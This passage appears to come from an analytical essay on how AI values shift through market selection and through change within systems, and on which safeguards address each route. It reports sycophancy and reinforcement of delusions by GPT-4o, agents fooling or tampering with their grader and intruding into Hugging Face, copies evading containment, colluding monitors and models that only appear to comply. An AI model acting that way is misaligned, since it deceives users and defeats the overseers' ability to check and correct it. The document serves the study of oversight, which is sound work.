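Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, tracks which AI companies its American business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. These percentages overlap because a firm can pay more than one company, and they don't measure how much each firm uses AI. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of firms using Anthropic or OpenAI used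 both.

Counting tokens gives a different ranking from counting customers. 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*, reported in August that more of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic than OpenAI. But Anthropic's Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens Ramp's customers bought, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Estimates for the general public differ even more. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) put ChatGPT at less than half the market in June. *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (Qué!, 2026) gave it 56.4% of web traffic in October, and *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave it over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. Some of the gap probably comes from counting apps as well as websites. Reading these figures as a trend would suggest a large swing towards ChatGPT that probably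 never happened.

The business figures allow a rough estimate of how much selection between the two leading companies could have mattered. Anthropic led OpenAI by 41% to 39% in May, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). If we treat customer counts as shares of a two-company market, Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% in May to 52.5% in October. Even if one company's models refused improper requests 30 percentage points more often than the other's, that shift would have changed the average refusal rate by less than half a point. The true effect could be larger, because customer counts don't show how much each firm buys. The estimate also leaves out customers moving between models from the same company.

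Use of open-weight models has shifted much faster. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the share of tokens going to Meta's Llama models on the platforms it tracked fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, two DeepSeek models reached 75.6% of tokens in June 2025 but had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026. Anyone who has downloaded these models can still run the same weights, so these figures are good evidence of large shifts in use among fixed systems. They don't show that the models' values contributed to the shifts.

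### Why people switch

Most explanations for switching concern quality and price. Сизов quotes Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, who said that developers increasingly chose GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and its rules on keeping customers' data. People interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) said they chose models by task and cost, and one spent more than $10 a day.

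Some interviewees stayed with a model because it already knew their context. Memory can therefore slow selection, since customers who leave lose the benefit of what the assistant has stored. They could even stay with an assistant whose stored memories had made its conduct worse.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people about seven chatbots in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their use, 82% used at least two. The survey asked how much each of nine reasons had mattered in choosing a chatbot. These included answer quality, value for money and agreement with the chatbot's content policy, which is close to a value. Content policy was Grok's distinctive attraction. Across all the chatbots, the two most common frustrations were content filtering and false statements.

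This supports the idea that some customers move towards systems that refuse less. But the survey recruited mainly from online technology communities, and only 35 of the 237 people in its main sample used Grok. A user who complains about filtering may have asked for something harmless. Awan and colleagues recorded what people thought of each content policy and did not test what the chatbots refused. The market-share figures do not measure values.

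Customers are often loyal to a brand, whose models keep changing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that six-month retention of new users on Anthropic's claude.ai had risen from 25% to 45%. When a developer replaces a model, customers who stay with the brand usually get the successor the developer chose. Higher retention therefore shifts influence over the AI population from customers to the developer.

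People still seem to direct most AI use in business. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that businesses' token use is stable through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, whereas autonomous agents would spread it more evenly. This pattern is closer to the breeder scenario than to the ecosystem scenario, though it does not show which behaviour people reward.

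### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of people trying to preserve a particular model for its manner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It did so, but kept the model available to software developers.

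OpenAI said in its announcement that it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Users gave similar reasons in their posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that 27% expressed an attachment such as companionship. Other users said they had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one Japanese user described the earlier model as "like a friend of my heart".

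GPT-4o, the model they defended, also behaved worse than its replacement, GPT-5, in one set of tests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They used the same 14 opening prompts with both models, in ChatGPT and through the service for software developers. Research assistants graded every reply for flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 on these behaviours combined. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn.

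Many people who campaigned to keep the model probably wanted its warmth without its encouragement of delusions, but keeping the model preserved both. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. Such a model would be selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense if its manner kept it in use to its users' detriment.

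The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, but by January only 0.1% of users chose it each day. If it behaved badly three times as often as the other models in use, removing it at 0.1% of use would lower the average rate of bad behaviour by only about 0.2%. Moving everyone from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at once would have lowered the rate by two-thirds. The daily figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because it counts only those who chose it over newer models. Even so, OpenAI's choice of default model probably affected the average far more than the loyalty of the users who stayed with GPT-4o.

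The campaign failed to preserve GPT-4o, but it may have had a more lasting effect on the model's successors. OpenAI says that the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so part of GPT-4o's manner may have survived in them. GPT-4o was also only partly a fixed system, since OpenAI had updated it repeatedly.

### The same tests on successive models

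Researchers can check whether successors' values are drifting in one direction by asking successive models the same questions. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three generations of four open-weight model lines. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of these tests. The truthfulness questions check whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the fairness questions check whether it relies on stereotypes.

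| Model line | Truthfulness, three generations | Fairness, three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 42%, 40%, 51% | 41%, 56%, 64% |
| Qwen | 43%, 51%, 25% | 41%, 65%, 43% |
| Mistral | 51%, 51%, 50% | 50%, 56%, 61% |
| Gemma | 45%, 35%, 30% | 32%, 30%, 65% |

Across all five tests, scores changed by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from chance alone. Nearly half the changes (47.5%) were declines. A good score for one model is therefore weak evidence that the next model of the same name will also score well.

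These results don't show conduct getting steadily worse, but they are a poor test of the evolutionary argument because all the models were small (at most 12 billion parameters) and Fan and colleagues did not weight them by use. The test results also depend on ability, since a model may avoid a stereotyped answer by reading the passage more carefully, without giving fairness any more weight.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared releases in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on values such as psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. From GPT-2 to GPT-5, the models' values converged into an increasingly compact and coherent set, while the direction of change differed between families. If systems in use became more alike, selection would have fewer differences to act on. But GPT-2 was a very weak model that had trouble answering any question consistently, so some of the convergence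 may reflect greater ability.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can also change while keeping the same name. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that they differed greatly on several tasks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

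Kirgis and colleagues found a larger change in the version of ChatGPT's everyday model that OpenAI offers software developers under a name ending in "latest". They compared results on 14 prompts from an August 2025 test, run soon after GPT-5's launch, with results from their own test in October. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the reversal.

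When a deployed AI starts behaving differently, the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or some other change to the service. Outsiders can't tell whether the system changed or a different model replaced it.

The same study shows why testing the model alone may be a poor guide to what users experience. Based on OpenAI's documentation, Kirgis and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT and the developer service ran the same underlying models. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer service as in ChatGPT, and suggested outside help about one-fortieth as often.

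A model's measured behavior can change even when its name should refer to a fixed checkpoint. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias when answering moral questions halved within seven weeks, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Another component matched the earlier result to three decimal places. The researchers could not identify the cause and found no notice of a change from the provider.

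To tell such shifts from noise, Kaplan recommends first testing the same model twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed. In Kaplan's experiments, 30 questions per trait were enough to detect a shift of about 3 points in a model with stable answers and 6 to 11 points in less stable ones. Readings also differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

A test can also miss a real change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model seemed no more likely to take opportunities to expand its own resources or access than a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it declined them 30 percentage points less often than that copy. A company that shortened or disabled reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that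 earlier tests had missed.

### Memory in everyday use

Changes to weights and memory can happen at the same time. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of psychological harm, most of them involving ChatGPT. The harm began most often between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. More people were also using chatbots. Because the timing fits all three explanations, we can't tell from it how much memory contributed.

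Kirgis and colleagues could not settle the question either, because their tests excluded memory. They used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next. They suspect that memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions, but they did not test this.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw agents are a more visible example of memory and self-editing outside the laboratory. OpenClaw is an open-source program that keeps an AI agent running on its owner's computer. The owner can set up the agent with text files, including SOUL.md, which describes its character, and MEMORY.md, which stores information between sessions. *Autoreflection* (2026) explains that the agent rereads these files regularly and can edit SOUL.md itself. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but people are supposed only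 to watch.

*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) collects several early findings about content on the site. About 18% of posts contained language urging other agents to act. One classification rated 93% of content in technology forums as safe, but only 40% in political forums. Votes also pushed cryptocurrency promotions and manifestos against humans to prominent positions. However, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that enforced norms.

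The network's behaviour also changed over time. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), agents at first discussed one another's posts, then went through a spam crisis, and later mostly broadcast their own messages instead of replying. Individual agents may have learned to broadcast rather than reply, but the change could also have come from new agents with different habits joining the network.

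Another explanation is the site's own instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how an agent that joins Moltbook is told to download a file from the site every 30 minutes and follow its steps, such as checking the feed and perhaps posting. Moltbook's operators could change the behavior of every agent that follows this file by editing it. The study's hypothesis is that agents do what the file tells them and ignore rules in documents they only consult.

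A further problem is that people can write or direct what agents post. Owners can write the files that give their agents a character. An agent can register with a single unauthenticated request, and a person then confirms the account by email and a post on X. This process would not stop someone from using a script to publish their own writing as an agent's. A post describing how an agent rewrote its own "soul" may be accurate, made up by the model, or written on the owner's instructions.

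Such a post is therefore an anecdote until someone can compare the file before and after the edit and test the agent with each version. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the files stay on private machines and cannot be accessed from Moltbook. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* recommends adding records of agents' actions and running longer studies. These studies show that agents can edit their instructions and that posting on the site changed, but without such data they do not establish that self-editing changed any agent's values.

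### The data a full split would need

To use the Price equation to divide a real shift in values between selection among systems and change within them, an analyst would need three kinds of data about the same systems over the same period.

| Data needed | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use of each version, at the start and end | Token shares for some models, and customer counts for companies | Use of every version, including those behind one product name |
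| Repeated value tests on fixed versions | Tests of successive models, many of them small | Regular tests of widely used products as customers encounter them |
| Records of changes to memory and instructions | Private files and logs | Dated copies that researchers can test |

The analyst would also need to know which models descend from which, to tell successors from newcomers. None of these studies combines all the data, and none measures how much of an observed shift in values came from selection and how much from change within systems. A large developer could probably do much of this privately for its own products, because it knows which version served each customer and can keep old versions to retest.

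For open-weight models, outsiders could already partly separate the effects of selection from those of change within systems. *State of AI* (2026) tracks the weekly token shares of leading open-weight models on OpenRouter, and anyone can download those models and give them the same test. Multiplying each model's change in share by its test score and adding the results would show how much the average score had moved because customers switched models. This calculation would omit any changes caused by each customer's own instructions and memory.

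Testing on this scale is practical. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports 810 simulated conversations about mental health with nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 3, Grok 4 and two releases of Claude. Records of agents' memory are harder to obtain because they may contain private messages or customers' accounts. Owners could keep dated copies of their agents' files, run a standard test on each copy with and without the memory, and publish only the scores.

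## Which safeguards work against which route

Most safeguards either keep an individual system from changing or influence which systems people copy, buy and keep. Deleting an assistant's notes can undo a change they caused, but it won't bring back customers who have moved to a laxer model.

### Keeping one system steady

A developer that leaves a model's weights fixed after release rules out change through further training, such as nightly training on customer ratings. Memory, instructions and the software around the model can still change, as the workflow in Shao and colleagues' experiment did. Customers can also still switch between systems, so even freezing systems A and B completely would have prevented only 38% of the fall in the worked example. A permanent freeze would also prevent developers from retraining a model to correct a fault.

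Memory resets limit how much an assistant's saved notes can change its behavior. Suppose notes lower the assistant's refusal rate steadily from 80% to 55% over a year. Clearing them every three months would keep the rate at about 74% or higher and raise the year's average from 67.5% to about 77%. Resets offer less protection against a sudden change, like the one in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation. They also don't remove a habit that the assistant has already written into a tool it will reuse.

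A reset also erases notes that customers find useful, so some may switch to an assistant that isn't reset. A reset rule that applied to every supplier would remove that reason to switch. Another option is to limit how much old material the assistant can recall. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, a design that recalled only recent events led to fewer violations than designs that searched widely through old material.

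Repeated testing corrects nothing unless someone acts on a bad result. An owner could decide in advance to reset the system or return to an earlier version if its score drops by more than five points. The threshold has to exceed the ordinary variation between tests, since Kaplan found that changing the server alone could move a score by about three points.

A hard prohibition can work against both routes. If accounting software rejects past dates, no assistant can backdate an invoice in it, whatever the assistant's notes contain and whichever model the customer chose. But someone has to foresee the forbidden action and describe it precisely, and customers can switch to software without the rule unless the law requires the rule everywhere.

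Hendrycks proposes a more flexible prohibition, an "artificial conscience", which is a separate module that assesses each action an agent is considering and removes the unacceptable ones. It could block harm even from an agent that had planned all along to stop cooperating after release, provided the agent couldn't disable it. He also recommends requiring honesty and inspecting networks for signs of deception, but doubts that any of these methods is enough. An agent might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe, and so pass a test of honesty. People deceive themselves in the same way. In one survey he cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

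### Legal rules for systems that change

The European Union's AI Act requires a provider to assess a "high-risk" system before putting it on the market. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary bookkeeping, so the accounting assistant would probably fall outside these rules. Several of the Act's articles deal with changes to a system after it is on the market.

| Article | What it provides |
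|---|---|
| 3(23) | A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose |
| 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the first assessment |
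| 15(4) | Developers of systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs |
| 25 | Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties |
| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life |

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. With some exceptions, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption gives providers a reason not to redesign old systems,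 which limits change within them but may help older, laxer systems keep their customers.

It is unclear how the exemption for planned changes would apply to memory. A provider can plan for an assistant to keep notes without knowing what the notes will contain. If the provider documented only the memory feature, a regulator could reasonably argue that a 25-point fall in refusals was not determined in advance.

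The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, started to apply in August 2025. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies another company's model should count as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that. But the insecure-code experiments changed a model's overall character with a small amount of training, so compute is a poor measure of how much a model's values have changed.

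The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The modified device should keep its original intended use. Changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new review.

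A developer could write a similar plan for an assistant that learns from customers. The plan might permit nightly training as long as the refusal rate on a fixed set of questions stayed within two percentage points of the approved version's rate. Comparing each update only with the previous one would be a mistake, because 25 permitted updates that each lost one point would lower the refusal rate from 80% to 55%.

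The EU's and the FDA's reassessment rules would not apply if customers moved from a strict model to a lax one, because neither model would have changed. But under the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, the Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This helps regulators identify widely used models, but it doesn't limit how customers divide their work among models.

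### Approving models one at a time

Release gates keep some successor models from reaching customers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because an unreleased model can help choose or design its successors. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest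 of the three. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

A gate gives less protection if developers retrain each rejected model until it passes, since some models may learn to pass the test without improving. Even an accurate gate has no effect on competition among the models it approves. Suppose a regulator approved any model that refused at least 40 in 100 improper requests. The strict and lax accounting models, which refuse 90 and 40, would both pass. The average number refused could then fall from 80 to 55 as customers switched to the lax model, without any model breaking the rule.

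To guarantee an average of 70 by approving models separately, the regulator would have to ban every model below 70. Alternatively, it could set a minimum for the average itself, as US fuel-economy standards do for the vehicles each manufacturer sells. In this example, the lax model could then handle at most 40% of the work. Such a rule requires use-weighted monitoring, which combines regular tests of each version with figures on how much people use it. This monitoring would also detect a change in a single widely used system, provided the tests included the instructions and memory that customers run. The rule would not limit total harm, though, which could still grow with use.

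Hendrycks gives a broader reason not to rely on checking agents separately. An agent's goal may be correct and still not be achieved, because other agents' goals conflict with it or because their combined actions have effects that none of them intended. He calls this "goal subordination". In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture campaigned for Americans to eat more cheese while the FDA was urging them to eat less saturated fat. He also cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods become highly segregated even though every resident wants some diversity. He argues that regulators need to test agents together and influence how they interact, as well as setting each one's goals.

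### Slowing the succession of models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI models helping to build better models, which then do the same.

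The speed limit is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

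A 14-day wait would by itself still allow 26 generations of models a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Fewer generations mean fewer chances for a misaligned model to shape its successor. But a wait doesn't make any particular handover safer unless evaluators use the time to find faults and someone can act on what they find. A wait also has no effect on memory or on customers' choices among existing models.

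The SAFE draft would let the government impose more direct limits by requiring companies to keep growth in capabilities or development resources within set bounds. The government could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, which would keep people in charge of which models have successors.

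### Limits on copying, and recall

In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues recommend controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material and reshaping the pressures that select them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts their central demand more strongly, saying that AI reproduction must stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

Rana and Singh try to turn these principles into rules that an auditor could check. They would assess systems for five features: an agent that can copy itself, changes that persist from one copy to the next, a source of variation, pressures that favour some variants, and access to outside resources such as cloud computers. Developers of high-impact agents would have to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves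 without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would run shutdown tests set in advance.

Records of memory would help when a company copies an assistant along with what it has learned, as in the ten-office example. An investigator could use a record of each copy's notes to find the office where the notes first changed. Limits on self-copying alone would not have helped, because the company made the copies, not the assistant.

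Lo and Zhao provide theoretical support for limiting autonomy. They prove that, under their assumptions, AI that relies entirely on people to restore it after shared failures can't drive the human population to zero. As the human population falls, people can restore less AI, so repeated failures shrink the AI population. In one simulation, humans declined, the AI population collapsed, and humans then recovered. Avoiding extinction is a minimal kind of safety, since people could still suffer enormous losses before the recovery.

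Recalling a model is easiest when one company runs every copy. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours because customers used the model on the company's servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can ask hosting services to remove them, but can't delete private copies. Revoking the model's signature doesn't help either if the computer running a copy never checks signatures. The decision to publish an open-weight model therefore matters much more than any later power to withdraw it.

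People must also be willing to recall systems. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs legal rights for the next several decades, because rights could limit people's ability to decide which systems survive. He also recommends not building AIs that can suffer, to avoid wronging them. The campaign to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows that users can resist a model's retirement even when the model has no legal rights.

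### Changing what pays

Liability can make a lax assistant less profitable without banning it. Suppose each backdated invoice brings the developer an extra $2 of business but costs the tax authority $100. If the developer had to pay that $100 for every invoice investigators traced, laxness would stop being profitable once they traced more than 2% of the backdated invoices. If courts found the developer at fault in only half of the traced cases, the threshold would be 4%.

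The details of the law therefore affect which behaviour spreads. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That might not cover an assistant that backdates an invoice at its user's request, since the user intended the action.

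Buyers can change incentives too. A tax authority could accept electronic invoices only from software that had passed a test, so lax assistants would lose business from everyone required to file them. This would affect selection without anyone having to prove harm in court, but it would give sellers a reason to tune their systems to the test.

Amodei argues that competition can already favour safety. He tells people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the argument. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate their reasons to show that they fit in at Anthropic, and that a company leading by example also speeds up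 the AI race.

Boudry cites a similar argument by Will Rinehart, who says competition has pushed companies to build better alignment tools and models now score better on alignment tests. In Eicher's simulations, however, test scores looked much the same whether or not the test tracked true value, so rising scores alone can't show that models are better aligned.

Market incentives act more slowly than a software update spreads. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached a huge number of users within days, long before a lawsuit or a change in purchasing policy could have stopped it. Market incentives also work poorly when one customer's assistant behaves badly because of its saved notes, since the developer and the customer may each blame the other. A quick reset or rollback is more useful in both cases.

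### Many suppliers, and AIs that police one another

Having several suppliers limits how much harm one bad update can do. If an update cuts a supplier's refusal rate from 80% to 40%, the overall average falls by 36 points when that supplier handles 90% of the work, but by only 10 points when it handles 25%. Running many agents on the same weights also concentrates risk. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, where a common fault could have affected them all.

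But having several suppliers also creates more room for selection, because if their models differ in how often they break rules, customers can move to the laxest. Diversity is therefore safest when suppliers use different code and infrastructure but their models all meet the same high standard of conduct. Faults would then be less likely to affect every model at once, and customers who switched suppliers would have less effect on the average conduct of the models in use.

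Hendrycks proposes another use for a varied population. His "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's idea of a collective with the power to keep order, would be a group of AIs that cooperate, with human help, to restrain selfish ones, much as groups in human societies unite against would-be tyrants. Selfish behaviour would bring less benefit because other agents would resist it.

He acknowledges that the group fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might collude against people. To prevent collusion, he thinks AI would have to remain dependent on humans, but competition would push against any dependence that made AI less efficient. Mohseni's model supports part of the worry about collusion, because monitors from the same AI population can fail to report their own kind. A group drawn from different developers would be safer than many copies of one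 model, and people would need a way to check it without relying on its own reports.

Regulation is the more conventional part of Hendrycks's plan. He cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs and later changes to them, and a 95% fall in US commercial aviation deaths over 20 years. Aviation rules often followed crashes, but he wants AI rules to come before disasters. He also calls for unprecedented international cooperation to ease competition between companies and between countries. Such cooperation would affect both routes, since a company under less competitive pressure could reject more candidate models and test its updates for longer.

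### Whether imperfect containment breeds resistance

Müller and colleagues warn that containment could make evolving AI harder to control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they compare containment to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. They argue that any control over AI that isn't completely effective will likewise favour the variants that can get around it.

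For example, suppose a million copies of an agent are spreading, and ten of them have a variation that helps them hide. In each round, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies and 40% of the hidden ones, and the survivors then double. After four rounds, an average of less than one ordinary copy remains, along with about 21 hidden ones. The hidden copies grow by 20% each round, so although the defenders seem to have almost won, there would be a million hidden copies after about 59 more rounds.

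The result depends on the ten unusual copies, because if every copy were identical, the sweeps would soon eliminate them all. Containment also favours escape only if escaped systems can multiply. A developer that deletes every agent caught leaving its test environment, and never copies one that escaped, selects against escaping. The warning therefore applies mainly to the ecosystem scenario.

Using several unrelated defences at once would help. If one copy in 100,000 could hide from one kind of sweep, one in 100,000 could hide from another, and the two abilities were independent, only one in ten billion could hide from both. A population of a million would almost certainly contain no such copy. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs for the same reason.

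Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, noting that people have eliminated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But he denies that this would be the end of the world. Some computer viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected, and decades of this contest have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. He expects feral AI to follow a similar course, with docile AIs helping to hunt it down. Using docile AIs this way is close to the Leviathan, although Boudry rejects much of the rest of Hendrycks's argument.

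He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond, but he thinks this is very implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He also notes that early humans wiped out several species of large animal, he thinks because they were far cleverer than their prey. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still behave much like domestic ones, so AI bred for docility might stay somewhat docile after escaping.

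The history of computer viruses is reassuring evidence that defenders can adapt, but it is weaker evidence about evolution because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves observed, most viruses multiply without varying. An ordinary virus also can't study a defence and plan a way round it. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which many of roughly 1,200 agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This behaviour arose without a long history of selection among escaped copies.

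Müller and colleagues do not address the virus comparison in their reply to Boudry. They argue that when society could collapse, policy should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The antibiotics analogy supports strong control before release more than it supports abandoning containment afterwards. Antibiotics still save lives despite resistance, and an imperfect sweep can reduce harm while defenders prepare a better one. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, harsher penalties can favour AI that only appears to comply.

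### Safeguards compared

The evidence for most of these safeguards comes from models, small experiments or other industries.

| Safeguard | Route addressed | What it misses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Change within a system through training | Memory, instructions, successors and switching | Certain for the weights, but agents with fixed weights still changed in experiments |
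| Memory limits and resets | Change within a system through memory | Habits saved in tools, and switching | Experiments with and without memory |
| Repeated testing | Detects change within a system | Rare failures, and it corrects nothing by itself | Kaplan detected small shifts in trained models |
| Hard prohibitions | Both, if every system must obey them | Harmful actions that nobody listed | Strong for actions that software can block, and Brennan and colleagues' model |
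| Reassessment after changes | Change within a system, and some successors | Switching, and small steps that add up | EU and FDA rules show it is feasible, not that it keeps values steady |
| Release gates | Successors | Switching among approved models, and later changes in memory | Calculations, and an analogy with aviation |
| Use-weighted limits | Selection, and change within widely used systems | Growth in total use, and private use | Arithmetic and fuel-economy rules, but no trial with AI |
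| Waiting periods | Successors that AI helps to build | Existing systems, and faults that testers miss | None yet |
| Limits on self-copying | Selection without human control | Copies that people choose to make | Lo and Zhao's model |
| Recall and retirement | Both | Downloaded weights | OpenAI's restoration of an earlier GPT-4o |
| Liability and purchasing rules | Selection | Untraced harm and sudden faults | Fines favoured accurate agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market |
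| Diversity of suppliers | Limits the reach of change within one system | Can give selection more variation | Arithmetic |
| AI Leviathan | Selection | Collusion, or one dominant agent | Analogy with human societies |
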